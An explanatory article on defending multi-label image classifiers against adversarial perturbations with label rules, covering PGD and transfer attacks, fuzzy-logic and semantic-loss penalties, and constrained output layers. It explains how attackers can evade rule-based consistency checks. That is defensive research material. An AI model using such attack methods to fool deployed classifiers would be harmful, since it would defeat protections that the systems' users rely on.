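# Label rules from domain knowledge as a defence of image classifiers against adversarial perturbations

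## Adversarial perturbations and rules between labels

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one or more labels for what the picture shows. Classifiers are known to be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are very slight changes to the pixels, computed to make the classifier return a wrong label although a person sees the same picture as before. Most defences work on the pixels or the training procedure. A smaller group works on the labels, using facts that hold for every picture, such as that a cat is an animal and that no animal is a vehicle. If a classifier returns *cat* for an image but not *animal*, at least one of the two answers is wrong, and a program can detect this without knowing what the image shows.

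Label rules come from domain knowledge, meaning what people already know about the subject. Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022) point out in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* that an expert needs less effort to write such rules than to label large batches of images by hand. Whether the rules also make a classifier harder to fool depends heavily on what the attacker knows.

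### How an evasion attack works

An evasion attack alters only the input to a trained classifier. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, traces such attacks back through the spam filters of 2004 to work from 1988. It dates an effective general method to 2013, when two groups independently began to compute the alteration from the classifier's gradients. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (the online copy of their 2013 paper), used gradients to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors.

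An image is represented as a list x of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel, and a perturbation as a list δ of the same length. The attacker looks for a δ that makes the classifier err on x + δ while the size of δ stays below a bound ε. Two measures of size are most common in the literature. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), and bounding it limits the total change. The L∞ norm is the largest single entry in absolute value, max |δᵢ|, and bounding it limits how far each colour value can move but lets all of them move at once.

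On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, d is 3,072 and the usual bounds are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. The L∞ bound lets an attacker shift every colour value by 8 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale. The L2 bound allows a shift of only about 2.3 steps per value if the change is spread evenly, but half the full range if only one value changes.

The workhorse for finding δ is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Starting at x, the attacker computes how the classifier's error would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, takes a small step in a direction that raises the error, and checks the bound. If the step has gone too far, a projection brings the image back to the nearest permitted point: for L∞ by clipping each entry of δ at ±ε, for L2 by shrinking the whole of δ to length ε. Then the cycle repeats, often some tens of times. (The method counts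 as "descent" because the attacker minimises the negative of the classifier's error.)

All this requires the gradient, and so access to the network's internals. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system. In NIST's definition that includes any defence, which makes the attack adaptive. A black-box attacker can at most send images and see the outputs, but can get around the missing gradient with a transfer attack. The attacker trains a substitute network, runs PGD on it, and submits the resulting images to the real target, which they often fool too. Melacci and colleagues test their defence against both kinds of attacker. Their black-box attacker knows neither the rules nor that a defence exists, but trains a substitute on data from the same distribution as the target's training data, which NIST would classify as "gray-box". Their white-box attacker knows the rules and optimises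 against them.

A defence that performs well only against the black-box attacker deserves caution. According to NIST, the field has a record of publishing defences that were tested against weak attackers and then broken by stronger ones. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial images, and Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences with adaptive attacks.

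Adversarial training is one of the few defences that have held up. The developer runs an attack such as PGD on the training images and trains the network to label the perturbed versions correctly. Madry and colleagues developed the method in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), where the network minimises its loss on the worst perturbation the attack can find. Adversarial training takes more computing time than ordinary training, because the attack has to run throughout, and the network usually loses some accuracy on ordinary images.

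In the April 2026 CIFAR-10 table of RobustBench, a public leaderboard, a network trained in the ordinary way labels 94.78% of clean test images correctly, but 0.0% after a standard battery of attacks has perturbed them within 8/255 in L∞. The top-ranked defended network labels 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% of perturbed ones correctly. Finer distinctions are harder to protect. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, the best entry labels 75.22% of clean images and 42.66% of perturbed ones correctly.

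The loss of clean accuracy is easier to overlook, because papers on robust models seldom report what an undefended network would have scored. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design. The adversarially trained models lost an average of 7.59 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the L∞ bound, and 17.47 on CIFAR-100 (13.96 for the ten models whose design matched exactly). A defence that needed no attacks during training and reduced accuracy less would be useful even if it protected less.

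### One label or several

The CIFAR leaderboards score single-label classifiers, which choose exactly one class per image. The last layer of such a network produces a raw score zᵢ for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_c))

The shares are positive and add up to one, so raising the share of *cat* lowers the combined share of all other classes. The classifier therefore cannot output "none of these" or "two of these" unless someone adds a class for it.

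A multi-label classifier treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question. It passes each label's score zᵢ through a sigmoid function, pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zᵢ)), and counts the label as present when pᵢ exceeds a threshold, commonly 0.5. Nothing in the output layer connects one label to another. With c labels, the classifier has 2ᶜ possible answers, including all labels present and none present, compared with c for a softmax classifier.

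If a classifier can combine labels freely, an attacker can choose which labels to change and which to keep. *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2019) defines a targeted multi-label attack by two lists, one of labels to flip and one of labels to hold fixed. Any remaining labels may change or stay the same. In the paper's example, a spammer wants an image recommender to mistake a spam picture for something harmless but still file it correctly under scenery, so that it reaches people who like scenery. A defender can also check such a classifier's output for contradictory combinations of labels, which isn't possible with a softmax layer because its answers are consistent by construction.

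Rules between labels can also be used in single-label tasks. The developer keeps the mutually exclusive classes that the user cares about as main labels and also trains the network to predict auxiliary labels, such as superclasses, parts or attributes, which the user need not see. In the version of CIFAR-100 that Melacci and colleagues use, the main labels are the hundred classes and the auxiliary labels are twenty superclasses. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) propose to recover auxiliary labels from a network after training, by fitting a small linear classifier to one of its inner layers for each concept. With one classifier for *red* and one for *octagonal*, a developer can check a rule such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign" on a network that has an output for *stop sign* but none for the other two concepts.

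### Four labels and four rules

The running example in Melacci and colleagues has the labels cat, animal, motorbike and vehicle, and these rules, in which the arrow means "implies":

- cat ⇒ animal
- motorbike ⇒ vehicle
- vehicle ⇒ not animal
- cat or animal or motorbike or vehicle

The rules for cats and motorbikes are hierarchy rules, which place one class inside another. "Vehicle implies not animal" is a mutual exclusion rule, which allows at most one of the two labels, so it also means that an animal is not a vehicle. The long "or" is a covering rule, which requires at least one label from a list. Rules can also combine to imply others. A cat is an animal, an animal is not a vehicle, and whatever is not a vehicle is not a motorbike, so the rules together forbid *cat* with *motorbike*, although no single rule mentions both.

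Four labels, each present or absent, allow 2⁴ = 16 label vectors. Going through them all gives this table.

| | neither cat nor motorbike | cat only | motorbike only | cat and motorbike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **animal only** | admissible | admissible | breaks motorbike ⇒ vehicle | breaks motorbike ⇒ vehicle |
| **vehicle only** | admissible | breaks cat ⇒ animal | admissible | breaks cat ⇒ animal |
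| **animal and vehicle** | breaks the exclusion | breaks the exclusion | breaks the exclusion | breaks the exclusion |
| **neither animal nor vehicle** | breaks the covering rule | breaks cat ⇒ animal | breaks motorbike ⇒ vehicle | breaks both hierarchy rules |

Four admissible label vectors remain: an animal of no named kind, a cat that is an animal, a vehicle of no named kind, and a motorbike that is a vehicle. The other twelve each break at least one rule. The rules themselves hold only for suitable image collections. A photograph of a cat on a motorbike breaks the exclusion rule if the labels record everything in view, and a photograph of a teapot breaks the covering rule.

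Label rules differ from constraints on input features, although the literature calls both "domain knowledge". In network traffic, for instance, TCP flags can occur only in TCP flows, so a UDP flow record that contains them is visibly fake. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) found that up to 82% of adversarial examples in network-intrusion and phishing data broke such constraints, and that enforcing the constraints raised accuracy by up to 34%. They note that images have no such constraints on their features. Label rules can still be used with images because they apply to the classifier's output.

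### What an attack does to the related labels

A correctly labelled image of a cat has *cat* and *animal* present, and *motorbike* and *vehicle* absent. If a perturbation removes *animal*, it leaves a cat that is not an animal. If it adds *vehicle*, that label conflicts with *animal*, and if it adds *motorbike*, the required label *vehicle* is missing. Only removing *cat* gives another admissible vector, which describes an animal of no named kind. For each of the four admissible vectors, three of the four possible single flips produce a contradiction. To make the classifier label a cat as a motorbike without a contradiction, the attacker has to flip all four labels.

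The defence assumes that real attacks resemble these single flips. On this assumption, an attack on one label often leaves the related labels unchanged, and the predicted labels then break a rule. Melacci and colleagues sketch three cases. If a perturbation makes the classifier label a motorbike *cat* but not *animal*, the prediction breaks the hierarchy rule for cats. If the attacker suppresses the *animal* label on a picture of an animal, the picture ends up with no label at all, which only the covering rule forbids. If the classifier falsely labels a picture *cat* and also labels it *vehicle*, the prediction breaks the hierarchy rule without *animal* and the exclusion rule with it.

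*Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (2022) reports experiments that checked predictions against a label hierarchy from WordNet, a lexical database of English, either near the attacked label or across the whole hierarchy. Both checks detected attacks that ignored the relations between labels. The paper then used the same hierarchy to build attacks that escape detection.

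The counting argument, however, relies on labels changing one at a time. In most networks all the labels depend on the same inner layers, so a perturbation that suppresses one label may also suppress related ones. Dankworth and Schwalbe suspect, without measurements, that ordinary attacks often do this. An easy way to make a network miss a stop sign may be to suppress *red*, on which *stop sign* depends. The rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign" then counts as satisfied because its premise is false. Melacci and colleagues found that an attacker who knows the rules can also change the related labels on purpose, but needs a larger perturbation to do so.

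### Where the rules can act

A developer can bring label rules to bear at four points:

- **Training.** A penalty called the constraint loss, which is zero when a prediction agrees with every rule and positive otherwise, pushes the network towards consistent answers. This is soft enforcement: the finished network can still break the rules.
- **Output layer.** The developer builds the last layer so that only admissible label vectors can come out of it. This is hard enforcement.
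- **Rejection.** The system measures how badly a prediction breaks the rules and refuses to classify the image if the violation exceeds a threshold.
- **Separate reasoning stage.** Several detectors, say one for stop signs and one for octagons, each give an answer, and a further component weighs the answers against the rules to reach a final label.

If the output layer can produce only admissible vectors, a rejection test cannot detect an attack, because every output satisfies the rules. A cat image perturbed until the network classifies it as *motorbike* receives a consistent set of motorbike labels. Melacci and colleagues note that soft enforcement leaves more room for detection, because the network then tends to follow the rules near its training data and may break them elsewhere. All four uses also depend on the rules. The literature review in *A neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic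 Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* (2026) attributes gains in accuracy and interpretability to logical structure, and lists heavier computation and sensitivity to how the rules are specified among its drawbacks.

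## Turning label rules into a training penalty

A neural network learns by gradient descent. The training program computes a loss, works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect it, and shifts the weights to reduce the loss. A label rule such as "cat implies animal" can't be used directly in this procedure, because it is either true or false and a tiny change in a weight almost never switches it. The developer first has to replace the rule with a number that varies smoothly with the network's scores.

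### From true and false to scores

Melacci and colleagues use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. The sigmoid outputs of a multi-label classifier already lie in that range, so a score of 0.9 for *cat* can serve as the degree to which "this is a cat" is true. The words "and", "or", "not" and "implies" then need a meaning for numbers between 0 and 1. A triangular norm, or t-norm, supplies one for "and", and must agree with ordinary logic whenever both inputs are 0 or 1. The product t-norm simply multiplies. For two scores a and b, the full translation is:

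- not a: 1 − a
- a and b: a · b
- a or b: 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)
- a implies b: 1 − a(1 − b)

The rule "a implies b" fails only when a holds and b does not. The degree of that case is a(1 − b), so the rule's degree of truth is 1 − a(1 − b). The penalty is one minus the degree of truth, which is a(1 − b). Each extra condition in the premise adds a factor, so the penalty for "whatever flies and lays eggs is a bird" is fly · eggs · (1 − bird).

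The table applies this to the four rules of the running example and to three predictions for a picture of a motorbike. Scores are listed in the order cat (c), animal (a), motorbike (m), vehicle (v).

| Rule | Penalty | Clean motorbike (0.03, 0.03, 0.95, 0.95) | Careless attack (0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.8) | Consistent wrong answer (0.9, 0.9, 0.05, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat ⇒ animal | c(1 − a) | 0.029 | 0.720 | 0.090 |
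| motorbike ⇒ vehicle | m(1 − v) | 0.048 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| vehicle ⇒ not animal | v · a | 0.029 | 0.160 | 0.090 |
| at least one label | (1 − c)(1 − a)(1 − m)(1 − v) | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| **Sum** | | **0.11** | **0.91** | **0.23** |

The careless attack raises *cat* and lowers *motorbike* but barely changes the superclasses, and most of its sum comes from one broken hierarchy rule. The consistent wrong answer is just as wrong, but its sum is only a quarter as large because the penalty measures only contradictions among the scores. Its sum is 0.23, compared with 0.11 for the clean motorbike, because its scores are less extreme. If the attacker reached (0.95, 0.95, 0.03, 0.03), the two sums would be equal, because these rules treat the two branches alike.

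It also measures indecision. A network that scores all four labels at 0.5, predicting none of them as either present or absent, gets 0.81, nearly as much as the careless attack.

### The training objective

The constraint loss multiplies each rule's penalty by a weight μ, adds the results up, and averages over a set of images. Training then minimises

supervised loss + λ · constraint loss

where the supervised loss measures disagreement with the labels that people have supplied, and λ sets how much the rules count. Melacci and colleagues gave most rules a weight of 1. The exception was the rule that made the network choose among the main labels, which got 10.

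They chose the weight λ by cross-validation, which means training repeatedly on part of the data and scoring the result on the rest. They tried eight values between 0.01 and 100 and selected 0.01 for ANIMALS (pictures of animals with 33 labels, from *zebra* to *hoofs*), 0.1 for PASCAL-Part (64 labels for objects and their parts) and 3 for CIFAR-100. This 300-fold spread is consistent with *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2023), which found the weight difficult to tune and very influential.

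The penalty reduced violations of the label rules on clean test images but did not eliminate them, as one would expect from soft enforcement. In the networks whose last convolutional layer Melacci and colleagues also retrained, it cut the constraint loss from 0.38 to 0.09 on ANIMALS, from 0.96 to 0.44 on CIFAR-100 and from 2.45 to 0.84 on PASCAL-Part.

### Why missing labels matter

The constraint loss is useful when labels are missing. It depends only on the network's scores, so the training program can compute it for unlabelled images. If every training image had complete and correct labels, the rules would add no new information, since the labels would already satisfy them.

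Melacci and colleagues therefore withheld most of the labels in their experiments. On ANIMALS, only 30% of the 5,808 training images had any labels, and those images kept a tenth of them, or about three out of 33.

On a partly labelled image, the rules carry information from the marked labels to the blank ones. Suppose an annotator has marked *cat* and left *animal* blank. The supervised loss raises the score for *cat*, and as that score approaches 1, the penalty c(1 − a) pushes the score for *animal* up as well. On an image without any labels, the rules only push the network towards some admissible label vector, which may not be the correct one.

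### Satisfying a rule by switching off its premise

Like the stop-sign rule, "cat implies animal" is satisfied whenever its premise is false. The penalty a(1 − b) is 0 when a is 0, so a network can satisfy the rule by never predicting *cat*.

Gradient descent readily reduces the penalty this way. Suppose an unlabelled training image gets the scores of the careless attack, (0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.8). Raising *cat* slightly would increase the summed penalty at a rate of 0.66, whereas raising *animal* would reduce it at a rate of only 0.12. The hierarchy rule pushes *animal* up, but the exclusion rule pushes it down almost as strongly because *vehicle* is at 0.8. So training mostly lowers *cat*, which is the right correction if the image shows a motorbike but the wrong one if it shows a cat sitting in front of a car.

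At the extreme, the same tendency produces a network that predicts no labels. With all four scores at 0.02, the two hierarchy rules and the exclusion rule give a combined penalty of 0.04, less than they give on the clean motorbike. Only the covering rule gives a large penalty, 0.92. Melacci and colleagues warn that driving the premises to zero may also let an attacked image avoid rejection. As a rule of thumb, they advise larger weights for rules that favour switching labels on.

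Long premises make the problem worse. Under one ANIMALS rule, a bird that does not fly and has long legs, a long neck and black colouring is an ostrich. If each of the five conditions holds to degree 0.8, the premise holds to degree 0.33, so the penalty cannot exceed 0.33 even if the score for *ostrich* is zero. If one of them drops to 0.1, the maximum penalty falls to 0.04.

The CIFAR-100 rules are harder to evade this way because they run in both directions. A shark is a fish, and a fish must be an aquarium fish, a flatfish, a ray, a shark or a trout. A network that stops predicting *shark* but still predicts *fish* breaks a rule unless it predicts one of the other four.

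### Two ways to write mutual exclusion

On ANIMALS and CIFAR-100, each image shows exactly one main class. Melacci and colleagues write this rule in two ways in their supplement. For the seven main classes of ANIMALS, they use one large disjunction (albatross and none of the other six, or giraffe and none of the other six, and so on). For the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, they use a rule that at least one class is present, plus a hundred implications, each stating that one class rules out the other 99. The two forms are equivalent in ordinary logic.

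The large disjunction and the separate implications behave differently as penalties. With many classes, Melacci and colleagues found it hard to balance the disjunction against the supervised loss. The implications were easier to tune because the network could violate some of them while fitting the labels.

A little arithmetic with the product t-norm suggests what went wrong. Take a nearly perfect answer, with the right class at 0.95 and every other class at 0.05. The degree to which "the right class and none of the others" holds is 0.95 multiplied by itself once per class. That gives 0.70 for seven classes but 0.006 for a hundred. The penalty for the whole disjunction is then about 0.30 in the small case and 0.99 in the large one, so on CIFAR-100 an excellent answer looks almost as bad as a hopeless one. The slope is nearly flat as well: lowering one of the wrong scores reduces the penalty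 at a rate below 0.01. With separate implications, the rate is about 1 for each wrong score. (It is about as high for the right score, which the supervised loss therefore has to hold up.)

### Semantic loss

A penalty that changes when someone rewrites the rule in an equivalent form is awkward, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, designed one that does not. They read the scores as independent probabilities. Imagine that the classifier tosses a biased coin for each label, with the label's score as the chance of "present". The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the resulting label vector obeys all the rules:

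L = −log Σ (over admissible x) Π (labels present in x) pᵢ · Π (labels absent from x) (1 − pᵢ)

The definition leaves a constant factor open, taken as 1 here with the natural logarithm.

Suppose the rule is that exactly one of *animal* and *vehicle* holds, and their scores are 0.2 and 0.8. *Animal* alone has probability 0.2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.04, and *vehicle* alone has probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.68, and the semantic loss is −log 0.68 = 0.39 however the rule is written. Under the product t-norm, the penalty depends on how the rule is written. If it is a single disjunction of the two cases, the penalty is (1 − 0.04)(1 − 0.64) = 0.35. If it is a covering rule (at least one label holds) plus two implications (each label excludes the other), the penalty is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.48.

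The semantic loss also penalises outright contradictions much more heavily. For the three predictions in the table, it is 0.11, 2.30 and 0.26, compared with 0.11, 0.91 and 0.23 for the summed penalties. A single rule's t-norm penalty cannot exceed 1, but the semantic loss uses a negative logarithm, which grows without limit as the probability of an admissible vector approaches zero. Both methods give only a small penalty to the prediction that is wrong but consistent with the rules.

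Xu and colleagues tested the exactly-one rule on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With labels for only 100 images, the semantic loss raised accuracy from 78.46% to 98.38%. With labels for all the images, it made practically no difference (99.34% against 99.36%), which fits the point that rules add little to complete labels. They also compared the semantic loss with two fuzzy encodings of the same rule. One always had the value 1 and the other stayed within 0.01 of it, so neither gave the network anything to learn from. The penalty in the CIFAR-100 arithmetic was similarly flat, although it used a different fuzzy logic.

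The sum can require a lot of computation because it runs over every admissible label vector. With many labels, a program first has to compile the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications. Evaluating the circuit takes time proportional to its size, but for some sets of rules exact compilation is hard in theory. The computation for the t-norm penalties grows roughly in proportion to the number of rules. Both penalties add their computation during training. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) lists prediction that takes little computation among the advantages of putting logic in the loss rather than in the network.

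### How the choice of logic changes the gradient

The product t-norm is one of several ways to translate formulas into losses. Researchers call such a translation a differentiable logic. These logics differ most in their slopes, and gradient descent uses only the slopes. The next table applies them to the rule "cat implies animal", which the careless attack breaks with scores of 0.9 for cat and 0.2 for animal. The last two columns show how fast the penalty falls as each score changes.

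| Implication | Penalty when a > b | Value | Lowering *cat* | Raising *animal* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in Melacci and colleagues | a(1 − b) | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Gödel | 1 − b | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | a − b | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| Goguen | 1 − b/a | 0.78 | 0.25 | 1.11 |

The Gödel version can only raise the conclusion's score. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) judges that it performs poorly in practice for this reason, since lowering the premise's score is often the better correction. Most pictures do not show cats, so when a classifier predicts *cat* but not *animal*, *cat* may well be the mistake. The Łukasiewicz version corrects both scores equally, which *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) describes as a choice made out of distrust, because it ignores which of the two errors is more likely.

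The Gödel, Łukasiewicz and Goguen penalties are flat at zero whenever the premise scores no higher than the conclusion. The penalty that Melacci and colleagues use still has a slope there, and is 0.25 when both scores are 0.5. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* that flat regions are especially harmful when training includes a search for perturbations that break the rules. The search starts from an image on which the rules hold, where a flat penalty gives it no direction to follow.

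"And" poses a similar problem. If a logic combines two rules by taking the worse one, as Gödel's does, training receives no signal from the other. A connective is called shadow-lifting if improving either part always improves the whole. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) states that no differentiable logic can have every desirable property. The 2026 paper cites a theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas that no connective can at once be shadow-lifting, give the same result however one brackets three rules, and return a rule unchanged when combining it with itself.

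Each logic involves a trade-off. DL2 (Fischer and colleagues, 2019) adds penalties for "and" and multiplies them for "or", so stating a rule twice doubles its weight. The sum over rules in Melacci and colleagues has the same effect. Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), proposed by Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, combines two losses a and b into (1/p) · log(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ). This smoothed maximum gives most of the gradient to the worse violation and always gives some to the other. A larger p brings it closer to the true maximum. A QLL loss can also be negative, so a rule that holds comfortably scores better than one that barely holds, and the gradient does not vanish in either case.

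### Penalising the worst violation nearby

All the penalties so far apply to training images as they are. An attacker moves away from those images, and a network that obeys the rules on a photograph may break them a few brightness steps away. A stronger variant therefore penalises the worst violation anywhere within the permitted perturbation:

supervised loss on x + λ · max (over perturbations δ no larger than ε) of the rule loss on x + δ

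As in adversarial training, the program attacks each training image, but it tries to make the predicted labels break a rule instead of making them wrong. The method therefore loses the advantage of training without attacks.

The developer can choose which labels the network should avoid confusing. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues describe a DL2 constraint for CIFAR-100 that groups *baby*, *boy*, *girl*, *man* and *woman* as people, so that when the network misclassifies a man, it tends to choose *boy* rather than *bicycle*.

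Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues measured a constraint of this sort on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. If the picture shows a garment, its true class must score higher than every kind of footwear, and vice versa, for all perturbations up to 0.1 in L∞ (about 25 of 255 brightness steps). This rule refers to the true label, so unlike the rules about cats and animals, it cannot use unlabelled images. They checked each network with two attacks, one built from its own training logic and one from QLL, and with a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no violation exists. The figures are percentages of test images, averaged over five training runs.

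| Training | Correct on clean images | Own attack fails | QLL attack fails | Proved safe | Undecided after 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4 | – | 35.8 | 19.0 | 1.8 |
| DL2 | 86.9 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 |
| QLL (p = 1) | 84.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 97.4 | 2.0 |

The DL2 row shows that testing a network only with an attack built from its own training penalty can overstate its robustness. Under that attack, the DL2 network almost never confuses clothes with shoes, but a different attack breaks the constraint on 38% of the images, and the verifier can confirm only 31% as safe. DL2's penalty is flat wherever the constraint holds, so an attack built from it can easily miss violations nearby. QLL does far better but loses three points of clean accuracy. However, QLL's own designers ran the comparison, on very small networks that a verifier can handle, and they call the experiments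 purely demonstrative. The proof also covers only confusion between the two groups, so a perturbation may still make the network classify a shirt as a coat.

The same paper includes a true multi-label task, in which the network has to name the visible faces of a die in a photograph. Exactly one face of each opposite pair can be in view, so the rule requires the network to name exactly one. For perturbations up to 4/255, the verifier proved the rule for 14.7% of test images after QLL training (p = 5) and 6.2% after ordinary training, while none of the fuzzy logics exceeded 5.9%. The test set has only 68 images, and the results vary widely between runs. When the rule only forbade naming both faces of a pair, the QLL figure rose to 69.7%, probably because a network can satisfy this weaker rule by keeping its scores low, whereas the full rule also requires it to name at least one face of each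 pair.

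## Building label rules into the output layer

Unlike a training penalty, hard enforcement rules out inadmissible label vectors for every input, perturbed or not.

### Softmax over the finest classes

The simplest output layer of this kind is softmax, which enforces the rule that exactly one class holds and computes one exponential per class. A developer can add a tree of superclasses by summing class probabilities. For example, the probability of *animal* is the sum of the probabilities of all kinds of animal. If the classifier reports the most probable class and all its superclasses, its output satisfies the hierarchy, exclusion and covering rules. The layer cannot express rules between attributes, such as "whatever flies and lays eggs is a bird".

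Every softmax classifier on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 is consistent in this way, including the undefended RobustBench network that gets every attacked image wrong.

### The maximum rule

For multi-label classifiers, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, add a layer after the sigmoid scores that replaces each class's score with the highest score among that class and all its subclasses. If *cat* scores 0.9 and *animal* scores 0.2, the layer raises *animal* to 0.9. A subclass therefore never scores higher than its superclass, so the classifier cannot return *cat* without *animal*, whatever shared threshold the user picks.

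The layer can express only hierarchy rules. It adds no trainable weights, and it computes all the maxima at once from a square table recording which class includes which. For the hundred classes and twenty superclasses of CIFAR-100, the table has 14,400 entries, which a graphics processor can handle easily.

Training through a maximum needs a modified loss. Suppose a picture of a dog gets 0.3 for *cat* and 0.1 for *animal*. The layer returns 0.3 for *animal*, which is too low. Because the smaller score doesn't affect the maximum, the ordinary loss can raise the output only by raising *cat*, even though the picture shows no cat. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz propose a loss that counts a subclass's score towards its superclass only if the image shows the subclass, so training lowers *cat* and raises *animal*. The problem grows with depth. For a class with ten superclasses, the ordinary loss corrects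 a false score only once it exceeds 0.91.

### Layers that give probability only to admissible vectors

Deng and colleagues introduced hierarchy and exclusion (HEX) graphs in 2014. The developer draws a graph in which each link between two labels stands for a hierarchy rule or an exclusion rule. The layer converts the raw label scores into probabilities, giving zero to any label vector that breaks a rule. This takes the least computation when many exclusions leave few admissible vectors. HEX graphs cannot express covering rules, because those concern a whole list of labels rather than a pair.

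Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, extend the idea to any rule that "and", "or" and "not" can express. Their layer takes the network's inner features for an image x and gives each label vector y the probability

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(y) / Z(x)

Here q is the probability of y before the rules apply, c(y) is 1 if y is admissible and 0 otherwise, and Z(x) is the sum of q · c over all label vectors, which makes the probabilities sum to one. The classifier outputs the most probable label vector. If q treats the labels as independent, the negative logarithm of Z(x) is the semantic loss. A richer q can also represent labels that tend to occur together.

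Evaluating the formula takes time proportional to the product of the sizes of two compiled circuits, one for q and one for c. The circuits can be large, but Ahmed and colleagues ran the layer on hierarchies of up to 4,130 classes. MultiplexNet, an earlier layer with the same guarantee, needs the rules written out as a list of alternative cases, and for one of their path-finding tasks that list would contain trillions of cases. They also note that the extension of the maximum rule in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* covers only a certain family of rules.

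### Layers that correct a finished prediction

*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) presents a software package that builds a correcting layer from a text file of rules. The layer takes a vector of predictions and returns a vector of the same length that satisfies every rule in the file. A rule can be a clause (a list of labels and negated labels, at least one of which must hold) or a linear inequality between numerical outputs. A developer can attach the layer to a finished network, which adds one step to each prediction, or train the network with the layer in place. In a test without adversarial attacks on ROAD-R, a dataset of driving scenes with 243 hand-written rules, training with the layer raised mean average precision from 0.288 to 0.303.

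The package's example shows that a guarantee can cover little. It has four labels (*traffic light*, *red*, *yellow*, *green*) and four clauses, which together require a traffic light to show exactly one colour. Every clause holds when there is no traffic light, so 11 of the 16 label vectors are admissible, eight of them without a light. If an attacker suppresses the *traffic light* label, the layer therefore makes no correction.

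### One attacked image, two consistent answers

After the careless attack in the previous section, the classifier scored a picture of a motorbike as *cat* 0.9, *animal* 0.2, *motorbike* 0.1 and *vehicle* 0.8. The maximum rule raises *animal* to 0.9 and leaves the other scores unchanged. The scores now satisfy the hierarchy, but there is a new conflict because *animal* and *vehicle* both count as present.

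A layer like the one Ahmed and colleagues designed can resolve that conflict by dividing all the probability among the four admissible answers. The table shows the result when q treats the labels as independent, with and without the maximum rule in front.

| Admissible answer | Maximum rule first | Raw scores directly |
|---|---|---|
| Animal of no named kind | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Cat and animal | **0.86** | 0.32 |
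| Vehicle of no named kind | 0.04 | **0.58** |
| Motorbike and vehicle | 0.005 | 0.06 |

When the maximum rule comes first, the classifier labels the image a cat, which satisfies all four rules but is wrong. Without that rule, it correctly labels the image a vehicle but doesn't specify the kind.

But the same four scores could also come from a picture of a cat in which the attacker had suppressed *animal* and raised *vehicle*. In that case the maximum rule would undo the attack, and the second layer on its own would complete it. The rules exclude the contradictory vector without favouring any of the admissible ones, so the outcome depends on the design of the layer and on which scores the attacker moved furthest. (A network trained with either layer in place would produce different scores, so the example illustrates the mechanism and not a typical result.)

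The maximum rule also makes it easier for an attacker to add the label *animal* than to remove it. The attacker can add it by raising the score of just one kind of animal above the threshold, but removing it requires getting the scores of *animal* and every kind of animal below the threshold.

### Consistency without correctness

Even without an attack, an output layer that guarantees consistent answers can often give wrong ones. Ahmed and colleagues compared their semantic layer with the maximum rule on twelve hierarchical datasets, most of them from genetics. Both designs always gave consistent answers, but the semantic layer predicted the complete label vector correctly for 86.1% of cases on the easiest dataset and 1.9% on the hardest. It beat the maximum rule on eleven of the twelve datasets, so a better output layer can improve accuracy.

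Soft enforcement leaves a similar gap. The classifier in *A neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* predicts the correct fine class for about 86% of CIFAR-100 images and has a hierarchical consistency of 0.974 to 0.979. If hierarchical consistency is the share of images whose labels agree with one another, at least 11% of images receive consistent labels but the wrong fine class. The paper's abstract and stated contributions cover accuracy, calibration and consistency but mention no test on adversarial images, so the classifier's high consistency is not evidence of robustness.

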